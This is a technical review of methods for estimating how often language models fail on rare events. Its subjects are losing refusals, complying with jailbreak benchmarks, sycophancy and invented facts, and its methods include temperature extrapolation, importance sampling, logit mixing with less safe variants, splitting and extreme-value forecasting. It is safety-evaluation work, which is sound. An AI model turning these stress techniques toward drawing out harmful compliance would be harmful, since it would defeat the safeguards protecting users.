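The most likely failure mode depends on the temperature. Language models tend to produce repetitive text at low temperature and incoherent text at high temperature, and several researchers have looked for a sharp boundary between the two.

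Nakaishi and colleagues labelled each word that Pythia-160M generated with its part of speech, and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position was associated with proper nouns further on. At low temperature the association persisted however far apart the words were, because the text kept repeating itself. At high temperature it fell quickly with distance. Near T = 1 it fell slowly, as a power of the distance, which is also typical of human writing. Larger Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did small models trained on five other languages. Nakaishi and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition, like the one in which a heated magnet loses its magnetisation.

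Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, reports a similar change at about T = 0.8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Each model wrote ten long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick* at each temperature. The temperatures tested were 0.3 apart, so the results show a change between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 but cannot show how abrupt it was.

The boundary may not be sharp. Arnold and colleagues measured how easily an ideal observer could distinguish texts generated at neighbouring temperatures. For one prompt to Pythia-70M, the texts changed fastest at about T = 0.02 and T = 0.5, though these temperatures depended strongly on the prompt. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the change near T = 0.5 may be better described as a gradual crossover. They saw a similar change in a basic model that picks words by overall frequency and ignores the preceding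 words, whereas a phase transition in a magnet depends on its parts influencing one another.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, studied the effects of temperature without using a trained model. They defined an artificial language by a tree of grammatical rules, calculated the exact probability of every next symbol, and applied sampling temperature to those probabilities. In sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, the association between distant symbols weakened steadily as the temperature rose, but it followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and they found no critical temperature. Their language is much simpler than English, and they say the result does not rule out a phase transition in trained models. The result does show that a power law alone is not evidence of a phase transition.

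The temperature at which the change happens matters more to a tester than whether the change is a true phase transition. Even a true phase transition would look gradual in responses of ordinary length. If the change happens near T = 1, a test at T = 1.5 or T = 2 would be on the incoherent side and a deployment at T = 0.7 would be on the repetitive side. Truncation and training can move the boundary, so the tester should measure the share of all responses, including safe ones, that loop or turn to gibberish at each temperature. If that share rises steeply between two test temperatures, the higher one is probably too high for predicting failures at deployment.

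The responses in this measurement should be as long as those in deployment. In Mikhaylovskiy's samples, high-temperature text began as nonsense with recognisable sentences and broke down into strings of fragments as it went on. Howard and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens, so the models that stayed mostly coherent at T = 2.0 in their tests might not do so over several thousand tokens. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that modern models rarely repeat themselves at low temperature because repetition sets in only after more text than most tasks require.

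### Comparing which prompts fail

Two failures of the same mode may still have different causes. One sign of this is that different prompts fail at different temperatures. To check for this, the tester can rank the prompts by failure rate at each test temperature and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

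The loss rates that Howard and colleagues report for WildJailbreak illustrate the calculation, although here it ranks models instead of prompts. The order of the seven models hardly changes between T = 1.0 and T = 1.5 (rank correlation 0.99), but the correlation between T = 1.5 and T = 2.0 is only 0.67. Over that second interval, Llama 3.1 8B moves from the lowest loss rate to the fourth highest, and Qwen3.8-27B from third highest to highest. Extrapolating from T = 1.5 and T = 2.0 gave the worst predictions for these two models.

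The rank correlation across individual prompts can be low by chance even if the same prompts tend to fail at both temperatures, because most prompts will have few failures or none. To find out how high the correlation can get, the tester can split each prompt's responses at one temperature into two halves and correlate the halves. Suppose this gives 0.6 at both T = 1.5 and T = 2. The check passes if a half from T = 1.5 and a half from T = 2 also have a correlation of about 0.6. If their correlation is only 0.2, the check fails because different prompts are failing at the two temperatures.

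A few vulnerable prompts can cause most failures in deployment while barely affecting the rank correlation, so the tester should also check whether failures become more concentrated as the temperature falls. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 had a small logit gap, those prompts caused 12% of failures at T = 2 and 43% at T = 1.5. This increase suggests that they may cause most failures in deployment, where their actual share was 96%.

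Prompts can change order, and so fail this check, even if the mechanism stays the same. This can happen when one prompt has more failing tokens and another has a smaller gap, as with prompts X and Y in the first section. An average can hide such changes completely, as it did for Qwen3-8B's coding questions. Whether or not the mechanism has changed, extrapolating from a single line through the average failure rate is unsafe, and the tester should extrapolate separately for different groups of prompts.

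### Finding where a response leaves the safe path

A more direct check is to find the point at which each failing response became likely to fail. *Blink of an eye* (2025) describes a method that only requires making the model continue from a partial response, without access to logits. Li, Karan and Chen cut a response short at successive points, had the model finish it 100 times from each, and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They call a sudden jump in that probability a critical window.

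A tester can apply this to failing responses from each test temperature, sampling the continuations at the deployment temperature. If the chance of failure rises only once, the tester can find the rise in a 1,000-token response with about ten cuts, halving the remaining range each time. The check passes if the rise comes at the same kind of choice in failures from both test temperatures, and the model usually still fails when it continues from after that choice at the deployment temperature. It fails if the rises are scattered through the text in responses from the hotter temperature, or if the model recovers at the deployment temperature, which means the failure depended on continued sampling at a higher temperature.

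Refusals provide the strongest case that failures happen the same way at both temperatures. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mainly affects a model's first few output tokens. If so, a harmful answer may depend on one early choice between refusing and complying, and a higher temperature would only make the wrong choice more likely. Li and colleagues also describe jailbreaks as depending on an early choice, with safe and harmful responses becoming distinguishable in the first few tokens.

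Refusals tend to begin the same way. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with the same few words of apology. They also tested a defence called SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B, which is in effect an experiment on early tokens. SafeDecoding chooses the first two tokens without randomness, using a safety-tuned version of a related model, and Llama then samples the rest of the response at the test temperature. The table shows the share of greedy refusals that Llama lost.

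| Prompts | Ordinary sampling, T = 1.0 | Ordinary sampling, T = 2.0 | First two tokens fixed, T = 1.0 | First two tokens fixed, T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.3% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| XSTest | 0.9% | 7.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 1.5% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Doubling the temperature added between 6.4 and 7.7 percentage points to the loss rate under ordinary sampling, but less than one point on every set of prompts when the first two tokens were fixed. Most of the effect of temperature on Llama's refusals therefore seems to come from those two tokens. The experiment may overstate their role, because the safety-tuned model tends towards refusal. Using it also made Llama refuse about 63% of the JailbreakBench prompts that it would otherwise have answered, so the fixed openings may have committed Llama more strongly to refusing than its own openings would have.

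An early choice can involve more than two tokens. When Qwen2.5-7B left its usual opening at T = 2.0, most samples still refused, using different wording. A response fails only if it leaves the opening and does not then go back to refusing, and temperature can affect both steps. Howard and colleagues also found that internal features associated with refusal were active less often in the first few tokens at T = 2.0 than at T = 1.0, while comparable features unrelated to refusal did not change.

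We also can't determine the slope just from knowing where the choice happens. Llama's losses come mostly from the first two tokens, yet extrapolation from higher temperatures greatly underestimated them on WildJailbreak. Different prompts probably have different gaps at those tokens, and each prompt may have several ways to begin a harmful answer. Llama's truncation rule may also have contributed by allowing openings at T = 2.0 that it removed at T = 1.0. Newer models could depend less on their opening words, because developers can train them on example answers that begin badly and then change course. Li and colleagues explain why this training helps a model recover.

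In long reasoning, the decisive choice can come at any point. Li and colleagues searched answers to the MATH benchmark for critical windows, which they defined as jumps of more than 50 percentage points in the result's probability between consecutive cuts. They found at least one in 42.2% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen2.5-7B. In the other answers, the result was either likely from the start or became likely more gradually. Wrong answers contained critical windows more often than right ones.

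An early mistake also changes the distribution of every later token. In one of their examples, Phi-3 had to subtract one term of an evenly spaced sequence from the next and wrote the difference as 2d instead of d. The rest of its algebra was correct, but the answer was wrong. At a higher temperature, the same wrong answer could come from an unlikely token much later, and a grader who saw only the final number could not tell the two errors apart.

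Agents can go wrong at even more points because they carry out tasks over many steps. Li and colleagues mention a demonstration in which Claude stopped coding and began looking at pictures of Yellowstone. A failure like this may still depend on one choice, but that choice comes partway through the task, and the agent could make a similar one at many other steps.

Suppose an agent writes 5,000 tokens. The task fails if the agent gets one particular decision wrong, where the logit gap is 5, or slips at any token, where the gap is 15.

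| Share of tasks | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 0.67% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| At least one slip | 0.15% | 20% | 94% |

The decision causes about four-fifths of failures at T = 1, but slips cause far more failures than the decision does at both test temperatures. A line through the log-odds of all failures at T = 1.5 and T = 2 predicts a failure rate of 0.01% at T = 1, but the true rate is 0.82%. Correcting for response length raises the prediction only to 0.22%. If the tester located the turning points, they would find that most failures at T = 1.5 start at scattered positions and a minority start at the decision. They could then fit the two groups separately.

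### How probable the failure would be in deployment

With an open-weight model, the tester can feed a failing response back through the model and calculate the probability each token would have at the deployment setting. If the deployment truncation rule removes any token in the response, that exact response cannot occur. This check identifies failures that no user will encounter, like the one the manufacturer in Nelson's example spent so much to remove.

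The probabilities of individual tokens are more useful than the total probability of a response alone, which is tiny even for ordinary responses. If the tokens of an ordinary 200-token response have an average log-probability of −0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The tester can, for example, count the tokens whose probability at the deployment setting is below one in 10,000, and compare that count with the count for ordinary responses sampled at that setting.

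The check passes if failing responses typically contain only one or two more of these unlikely tokens than ordinary responses, at the point where the response starts to go wrong. It fails if the failing responses contain many more, spread throughout the text. Ten extra tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000, multiply the probability of a response by 10⁻⁴⁰ or less.

Some responses fail this check only because of their wording. A harmful answer sampled at T = 2 might include several bizarre words unrelated to the harm. The tester can keep the response up to the point where it first departs from a safe answer and let the model finish it at the deployment setting. If most of the new endings are also harmful, users could see the same failure in more ordinary words. The tester can also use the same token probabilities as weights to estimate the failure rate directly, but that is a separate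 method with its own difficulties.

### Predicting a rate that can still be counted

For the last check, the tester uses the extrapolation to predict the failure rate at a temperature between the test temperatures and the deployment temperature. The tester should write down this prediction before counting failures there, and should use the same prompts and truncation rule. The check passes if the predicted and measured rates agree within their combined uncertainty, and if that uncertainty is small enough for the tester to detect an error that would matter.

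For example, a product might run at T = 0.7 and be tested at T = 1.5 and T = 2.0, with a check at T = 1.0. Howard and colleagues' results for XSTest can stand in for such a test. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share of refusals under greedy decoding that were lost.

| Model | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | Predicted at 1.0 | Measured at 1.0 |
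|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1% | 9.7% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.2% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.6% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.1% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 7.6% | 0.21% | 0.94% |

Five models pass, and Qwen3.8-27B and Llama fail. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the prediction is 0.6% to 2.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.08% to 0.5% for Llama, and both measured rates are well above these ranges. The same two models had the worst predictions on WildJailbreak, so bad luck with one set of prompts is an unlikely explanation. A tester should not extrapolate either model's failure rate from T = 1.5 and T = 2.0 to T = 0.7.

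A pass is less informative than a fail. For most of the five models that passed, the check would miss an error smaller than about a factor of two, and errors usually grow with further extrapolation. In the example with a tail of gibberish, the prediction was too low by a factor of only 1.4 at T = 1.25 but by a factor of seven at T = 1. The check temperature should therefore be as close to the deployment temperature as is practical. After a pass, the tester can refit the line including the new measurement, which shortens the remaining extrapolation.

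### Which failures are likely to pass

Failures in short answers are the best candidates for an accelerated test. When a model replies with one word or chooses one of a few tools, it makes only one main decision, and the text is too short to have much chance of becoming incoherent. A tester who can read the logits may not need to sample at all.

For refusal failures, the evidence from Llama suggests that raising the temperature mainly affects the first few tokens, but it also shows that predictions can be inaccurate even when the outcome depends on an early choice. A tester should keep the same tokens available at every temperature, extrapolate separately for groups of prompts, and check the result at a temperature close to the deployment setting. Harmful answers that count as failures only if they are long and detailed can also become rarer at a high temperature, as in the earlier 200-token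 example.

Reasoning errors are less suitable for accelerated testing, because a wrong answer can come from a misunderstanding at low temperature and from a stray token at high temperature. A test may still work over a short temperature range if the tester can show that the errors occur at the same kinds of steps. Long agent tasks will probably fail several of the checks unless the failure depends on one identifiable decision. If it does, the tester can start many samples just before that decision, measure the failure rate for that step alone, and multiply it by how often the agent reaches that point.

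Repetition loops are the clearest case where the method does not apply. They become rarer as the temperature rises, so the tester has to count them at the deployment setting.

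## Estimating the rate without extrapolating in temperature

A tester who can read the probability of every token can estimate the failure rate at the deployment setting from responses sampled at the test temperature, without assuming a law that relates failure rates to temperature. The tester calculates how likely each response would have been at the deployment setting and weights it by the ratio of that probability to its probability at the test temperature. This method is called importance sampling, and statisticians have long used it for rare events. On long responses, it can need more samples than counting failures directly at the deployment setting.

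### Reweighting high-temperature samples

Let p(x) be the probability of a complete response x at the deployment setting, and q(x) its probability at the test temperature. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it is not. The deployment failure rate is then

Σₓ p(x) h(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of h(x) times the weight p(x)/q(x) over responses sampled at the test temperature. To estimate it from n responses, the tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test, however the failure rate varies between the two temperatures.

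The method requires only that every failure possible in deployment also be possible in the test. Raising the temperature never violates this condition by itself, because softmax gives no token a probability of zero. Truncation can violate it if the test removes a token that deployment keeps, because the estimate then leaves out every failure that contains the token. Removing a token only in deployment does not distort the estimate, because a response that deployment cannot produce gets a weight of zero, provided the tester calculates both probabilities after truncation.

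For token C from the first example, each C in a sample at T = 2 gets a weight of about 1/1,270 when the deployment temperature is 0.5. This weight is the reciprocal of the acceleration factor, which the tester has now calculated from the logits instead of inferring it from a curve. A thousand draws at T = 2 would give the rate at T = 0.5 with a relative standard error of about 13%. Direct counting at T = 0.5 would take about 1.3 million draws to reach the same precision.

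If the failure were a single token, the tester could read its probability from the logits without sampling. Reweighting is more useful when an early token largely decides the outcome but a judge has to read the whole response to recognise a failure. Suppose the first token decides the outcome, with a logit gap of 12, and the product runs at T = 1. The tester samples the first token at T = 2 and the rest at T = 1. The later tokens then have the same probability in the test as in deployment and cancel out of the weight, so every failure has a weight of about 1/400. Estimating the true rate of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 10% takes about 40,000 responses, compared with 16 million for direct counting. Extrapolating from T = 1.5 and T = 2 reduced the number of responses by a factor of only 3.9 for a failure with the same gap.

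### Why the weights break down on long texts

If the sampler stays hot for the whole response, the weight is a product of one ratio for every token, and small differences multiply. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the resulting error into two parts. For n responses, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true rate is

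(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + V/r]

where r is the failure rate in the test and V is the variance of the failures' weights after dividing them by their mean. The first part shrinks as failures become more common in the test. The second grows as their weights become more uneven. When failures are still fairly rare in the test, the saving over direct counting is therefore about

acceleration factor / (1 + V)

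If each token multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.02, 500 tokens multiply it by about 20,000. With an acceleration factor of 400, the tester would need about 50 times as many responses as direct counting would.

For the logit distribution used earlier to estimate the size of the tail, with a slope of 1.6 and 100,000 tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.06 is enough to reach a factor of 1.02 per token. At T = 1.5 each token multiplies the mean squared weight by about 2.5, and at T = 2 by about 12. Positions where the next token is nearly certain contribute much less, but a long response has many where it is less certain. Raising the temperature only to 1.03 would reduce the 20,000 to about 12, but failures would then be hardly more common than in deployment.

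Uneven weights also make the error hard to notice. If the weights are roughly lognormal and the mean of their squares is 20,000 times the square of their mean, a typical failure has a weight about 140 times smaller than the mean. The mean depends on a few enormous weights that most samples will not contain, so most estimates are far too low. In the earlier, more extreme example of a 200-token harmful answer, a tester at T = 2 would see no such answers and estimate a rate of zero. The estimate is still unbiased, because such an answer would appear about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ responses and have a weight of two trillion.

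A common check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A low value is a reliable warning, but a high value is less informative because the calculation includes only the failures that turned up. Yang and colleagues stress that observed weights cannot show whether the test missed some ways of failing.

One remedy is to raise the temperature only for the tokens that matter, as in the first-token example. For refusals, there is some evidence that these are the first two tokens, since fixing them removed most of the effect of temperature on Llama 3.1 8B. But raising the temperature only at the start can also miss failures that begin later in a response. Those later tokens are sampled at ordinary temperature, so the failures would be as rare in the test as in deployment, and reweighting the samples would not help.

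### Aiming the stress at the failure

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more common, and most unlikely tokens have nothing to do with the failure. Importance sampling works with any distribution that meets the condition above, so the tester can choose a better one. The best choice would be the deployment distribution restricted to failures. Every sample would then fail, every weight would equal the true failure rate, and the estimate would have no error. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, since that would require knowing which responses fail and how likely they are, but a tester can try to approximate it.

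Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem that much of the later work starts from. They fed random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, to transformers with one, two and four layers, and tried to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest logit. They established the true rates with about four billion samples each and chose target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct counting would nearly always return zero.

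One group of methods used importance sampling over the inputs, searching for strings that raised the target's logit and reweighting them. The other group fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extended it to the region where the model would output the target, without searching for failures. The better of the two methods in this group split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

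Importance sampling and extrapolation from activations both beat direct counting, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation from activations, because importance sampling has to find at least one failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Their experiments concern single tokens under greedy decoding, with all the randomness in the input, so the results do not directly show how to estimate how often one prompt produces harmful text.

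Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling in that setting. They first showed that single responses miss many harmful answers by putting 313 harmful requests to five models, once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. The number of samples also affected the ranking, since Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but more after 1,000 samples per request.

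Judging errors could account for part of this rise, because each of the 10,000 responses is another chance for a false alarm. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's false positive rate on its responses is at most one in 50,000, the rate that would explain the 17.9% if every alarm were false. The rate could be higher for models whose refusals are wordier or more hedged.

To estimate the failure rate for each request, Angell and colleagues sampled from a modified version of the model that fails more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original. A stronger modification produces more failures but also more uneven weights. To control this trade-off, they blended the modified model's token probabilities with the original's and switched to the original model after the opening tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the modification,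 the blend and when to switch, then kept those settings for the rest.

The estimates matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts. Its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

This comparison cannot reliably test estimates of very low rates, because the reference rates come from 10,000 samples per request. If a request's true failure rate is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that those samples contain no failures. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures, so for the remaining requests with that true rate, the reference rate would be about 58% too high on average. Their estimate that Llama would answer one request harmfully about once in seven million responses is well below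 any rate they measured by counting failures. They did check some of the rewordings with the highest estimated rates by direct sampling, and the results agreed with the estimates.

### A path between two models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, is the closest working relative of an accelerated temperature test. It also measures failures under stress and extends a line back to normal conditions, but the stress comes from a less safe variant of the same model. At every step, the sampler mixes the logits of the two models:

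mixed logits = a × original + (1 − a) × variant

The mixture is the original model when a = 1 and the variant when a = 0. The tester lowers a until failures are common and counts them at several values of a. The tester then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, using only the values of a where the rate is below 50%, and extends the line to a = 1 to estimate the original model's failure rate.

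Changing the sampling temperature is a special case of mixing logits. If the variant gives every token a logit of zero, the mixed logits are a times the original logits, which is the same as sampling the original at a temperature of 1/a. Raising the temperature to 2 therefore mixes the model equally with one that picks every token uniformly at random, and a straight line in 1/T is a straight line in a. This explains why gibberish spoils so many temperature tests. A variant that writes fluent but less safe text is a much better model to mix in.

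Logit path extrapolation was tested by its developers on Qwen 3 4B, with harmful requests that the model had refused in each of 100 responses. The test measured how well an estimate could separate the requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 responses from the rest. Logit path extrapolation separated them as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times more responses, and better than importance sampling from the same variant.

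That score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier prompts and might not carry over to measuring their failure rates. A tester who needs a rate would have to check some of the estimates against direct counts, as when extrapolating from high temperature.

The straight line is an empirical finding for whole responses. At a single position, the log-odds behave as they do in a temperature test, with *a* in place of 1/T. They are exactly linear in *a* if there is one safe token and one failing token, but if there are several failing tokens, a line extended from the variant's side will give too low a failure rate.

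Failures that the variant never shows are the extreme case. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million responses and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the variant says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. As the mixture moves towards the variant, only "numbskull" becomes common. The extrapolation then gives a rate of about one in a million for insults of either kind, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling from the same variant would also usually miss "buffoon", and in the rare sample that contained it, a huge weight would dominate the estimate.

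### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Splitting methods avoid sampling the rare event in one go. They multiply together the probabilities of several intermediate steps:

P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(failure | last step)

A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the step before. If the tester could draw 1,000 independent samples for each step, the final estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23% after 6,000 samples. Direct counting would take about 18 million samples to reach the same precision. The steps are hard to define because a language model's response does not come with a measure of how close it is to failing. It is also hard to produce new samples that have already passed the earlier steps.

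In adaptive multilevel splitting, the software chooses the steps as it runs. It ranks the samples by a score, discards the lowest, copies the survivors and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the current threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies this to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The samples are vectors of internal activations, and the score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The earlier importance sampling methods searched through text, and for the rarest targets they often found no failure and returned zero. Working with activations avoids that search. But the random changes follow a distribution fitted to the activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that fit is.

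When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the earlier method of recombining activations did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer might prefer that bias when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but might not when choosing between two models. Like the original benchmark, these tests concern the top token on random inputs.

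*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that works on ordinary responses. For example, the software might start 100 responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause them after a few tokens. Suppose 98 of them resemble refusals and two do not. The software then resamples so that each group has 50 partial responses, which share the group's original weight equally. Each response now has a weight of 0.0196 in the first group and 0.0004 in the second. The model continues all of them, and the software regroups them at later pauses. At the end, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that failed. If only five responses failed, all from the second group, and there had been no further regrouping, the estimate would be 0.2%.

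Every token comes from the original model at its deployment setting, so no mismatch between two distributions can build up over a long text. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, but poor groups can greatly increase the number of responses needed. In a test on a small story-writing model, toxic continuations of one opening had a rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. To match the precision of direct counting, random groups needed over five times as many responses, and groups based only on how toxic the text already was needed more than twice as many. The best groups used the model's internal activations early on and the toxicity score later, and needed fewer responses than direct counting by a factor of 2.16.

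That is a small saving, and the paper's accuracy figures are less certain than they look. The paper reports average errors of 1% to 4% for its best groupings, but the reference rate comes from about 13 failures in a million responses and could easily be off by a quarter.

Liu and colleagues also tested three categories of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. Their average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference, compared with 31% to 129% when they ran Angell and colleagues' method. The failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to measure by direct counting. In their run of Angell and colleagues' method, the modified model failed less often than the original in two of the three categories, so it did not speed up the test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods would perform on rare failures.

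A weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in the story test, which raised the true rate from about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and recalculated each estimate from the existing samples. The ensembles that used internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new true rate. Angell and colleagues' method, tuned for the original threshold, underestimated it by 58% because its samples contained too few of the milder responses that now counted as failures. Narrowly targeted sampling is therefore risky when testers expect to dispute later whether hedged or borderline answers count as failures.

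### Training a model to fail

Yang and colleagues train the sampling distribution, starting from a copy of the original model. They adjust the copy's parameters in small steps, rewarding changes that make the failure more likely and penalising departures from the original's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, they sample from the copy and reweight the samples as usual.

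Most of their tests estimate the probability that a particular token appears somewhere in 10 to 50 tokens of text. For tokens with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ of appearing in 50 tokens from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while direct counting needed 92 million. The method used about 950 times less compute, including the compute for training. For events this rare, the reduction was more than 800-fold at every text length and accuracy target they report.

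The method saved much less on events that required three words. When the words had to appear in a fixed order, the net effect ranged from a 35-fold saving for the rarest combination to a 59-fold loss for the most common. When they could appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. Training is worthwhile only if the failure is rare enough, which in these tests meant rarer than about one in 20,000. Harmful answers can take far more forms than three words in any order, and a tester would also need a training signal that rises as the model gets closer to giving one.

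For single tokens, there is an even simpler method, which Yang and colleagues used to find the true rates. They sampled ordinary responses and, at every step before the token had appeared, recorded the probability that it would come next. The average of the sum of these probabilities is exactly the probability that the token appears:

P(token appears) = average over responses of Σₜ P(token comes next at step t), counting only steps before its first appearance

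Every response contributes to the estimate, even if the token never occurs. For the rarest tokens in the 50-token tests, the standard error was below 1%. If the failure is a single forbidden token, such as the name of a tool that an agent must not call, a tester can use this formula at the deployment setting without raising the temperature or modifying the model.

### Extrapolating over the number of prompts

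The methods so far estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt or set of prompts. Jones and colleagues address a different problem, that users will send far more prompts than a tester can try. They measure the failure rate of each prompt in a small test set and use those rates to forecast the highest failure rate among a much larger number of prompts. They keep the model and temperature the same.

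Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p(n) is the failure rate that one prompt in n exceeds, the theory suggests that for large n

−ln p(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a rate above one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, as n rose tenfold. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 1.7% of the time.

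Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the models and numbers of requests they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

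For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, instead of the rate of harmful answers. Measuring that rate would have meant sampling each request thousands of times, which would have taken too much compute. In a smaller check with 10,000 requests, they sampled real responses, usually 100 per request, and the riskiest requests often followed the same law. They suggest using importance sampling to estimate each request's failure rate more efficiently, which would remove the need for the substitute. Angell and colleagues later did this with 7,725 reworded requests, using estimates from 30% of them to predict the worst risks in the other 70%.

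The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's refusals or a new group of users arrives. Like the bootstrap over prompts, the method cannot detect a vulnerable kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test.

### Choosing between the methods

The savings in the table come from different tasks and measures of accuracy, so they do not rank the methods.

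| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Saving shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature extrapolation | Control of the temperature | Log-odds are linear in 1/T | 3.9 times in theory for a gap of 12 |
| Reweighting high-temperature samples | Temperature and token probabilities | Weights stay fairly even | About 400 times in theory if only the first token is hot; a loss on long hot texts |
| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Model weights and a known input distribution | The search finds the main causes of failure | Useful estimates down to 10⁻⁹ from 65,536 runs |
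| Modified model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The modified model fails in the same ways | 10 to 20 times |
| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of the model and a less safe variant | Log failure rate is linear along the path | Up to 30 times, for sorting prompts |
| Splitting on activations | Internal activations | The fitted distribution is accurate | Lower error than earlier methods under some scoring rules |
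| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial responses, and ideally internal activations | Groups separate promising responses from the rest | Up to 2.2 times |
| Trained model (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a training signal | Training covers every main way of failing | Over 800 times for very rare single tokens; from a 35-fold saving to a large loss for three words |
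| Forecasting over prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Failure rate of each test prompt | Same distribution of prompts, regular tail | Forecasts for 100 times more prompts, 86% within a factor of ten |

Outside testers of the leading commercial models often cannot change the temperature or read token probabilities, which rules out most of these methods. They can still count failures directly and forecast over prompts. They can also run a weighted ensemble if the service lets them continue a partial response. Without internal activations, however, they would have to base the groups on a failure score, and that did worse than direct counting in the story test.

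A tester with the model's weights has better options than raising the temperature for the whole response. For harmful answers to known requests, the modified models of Angell and colleagues have the most direct supporting evidence, which covers failure rates down to about one in 10,000. No method in the table has been directly confirmed on realistic harmful text at lower rates, so the best available check is whether two methods with different assumptions agree. For example, a weighted ensemble and a modified model are unlikely to miss the same failures for the same reason.

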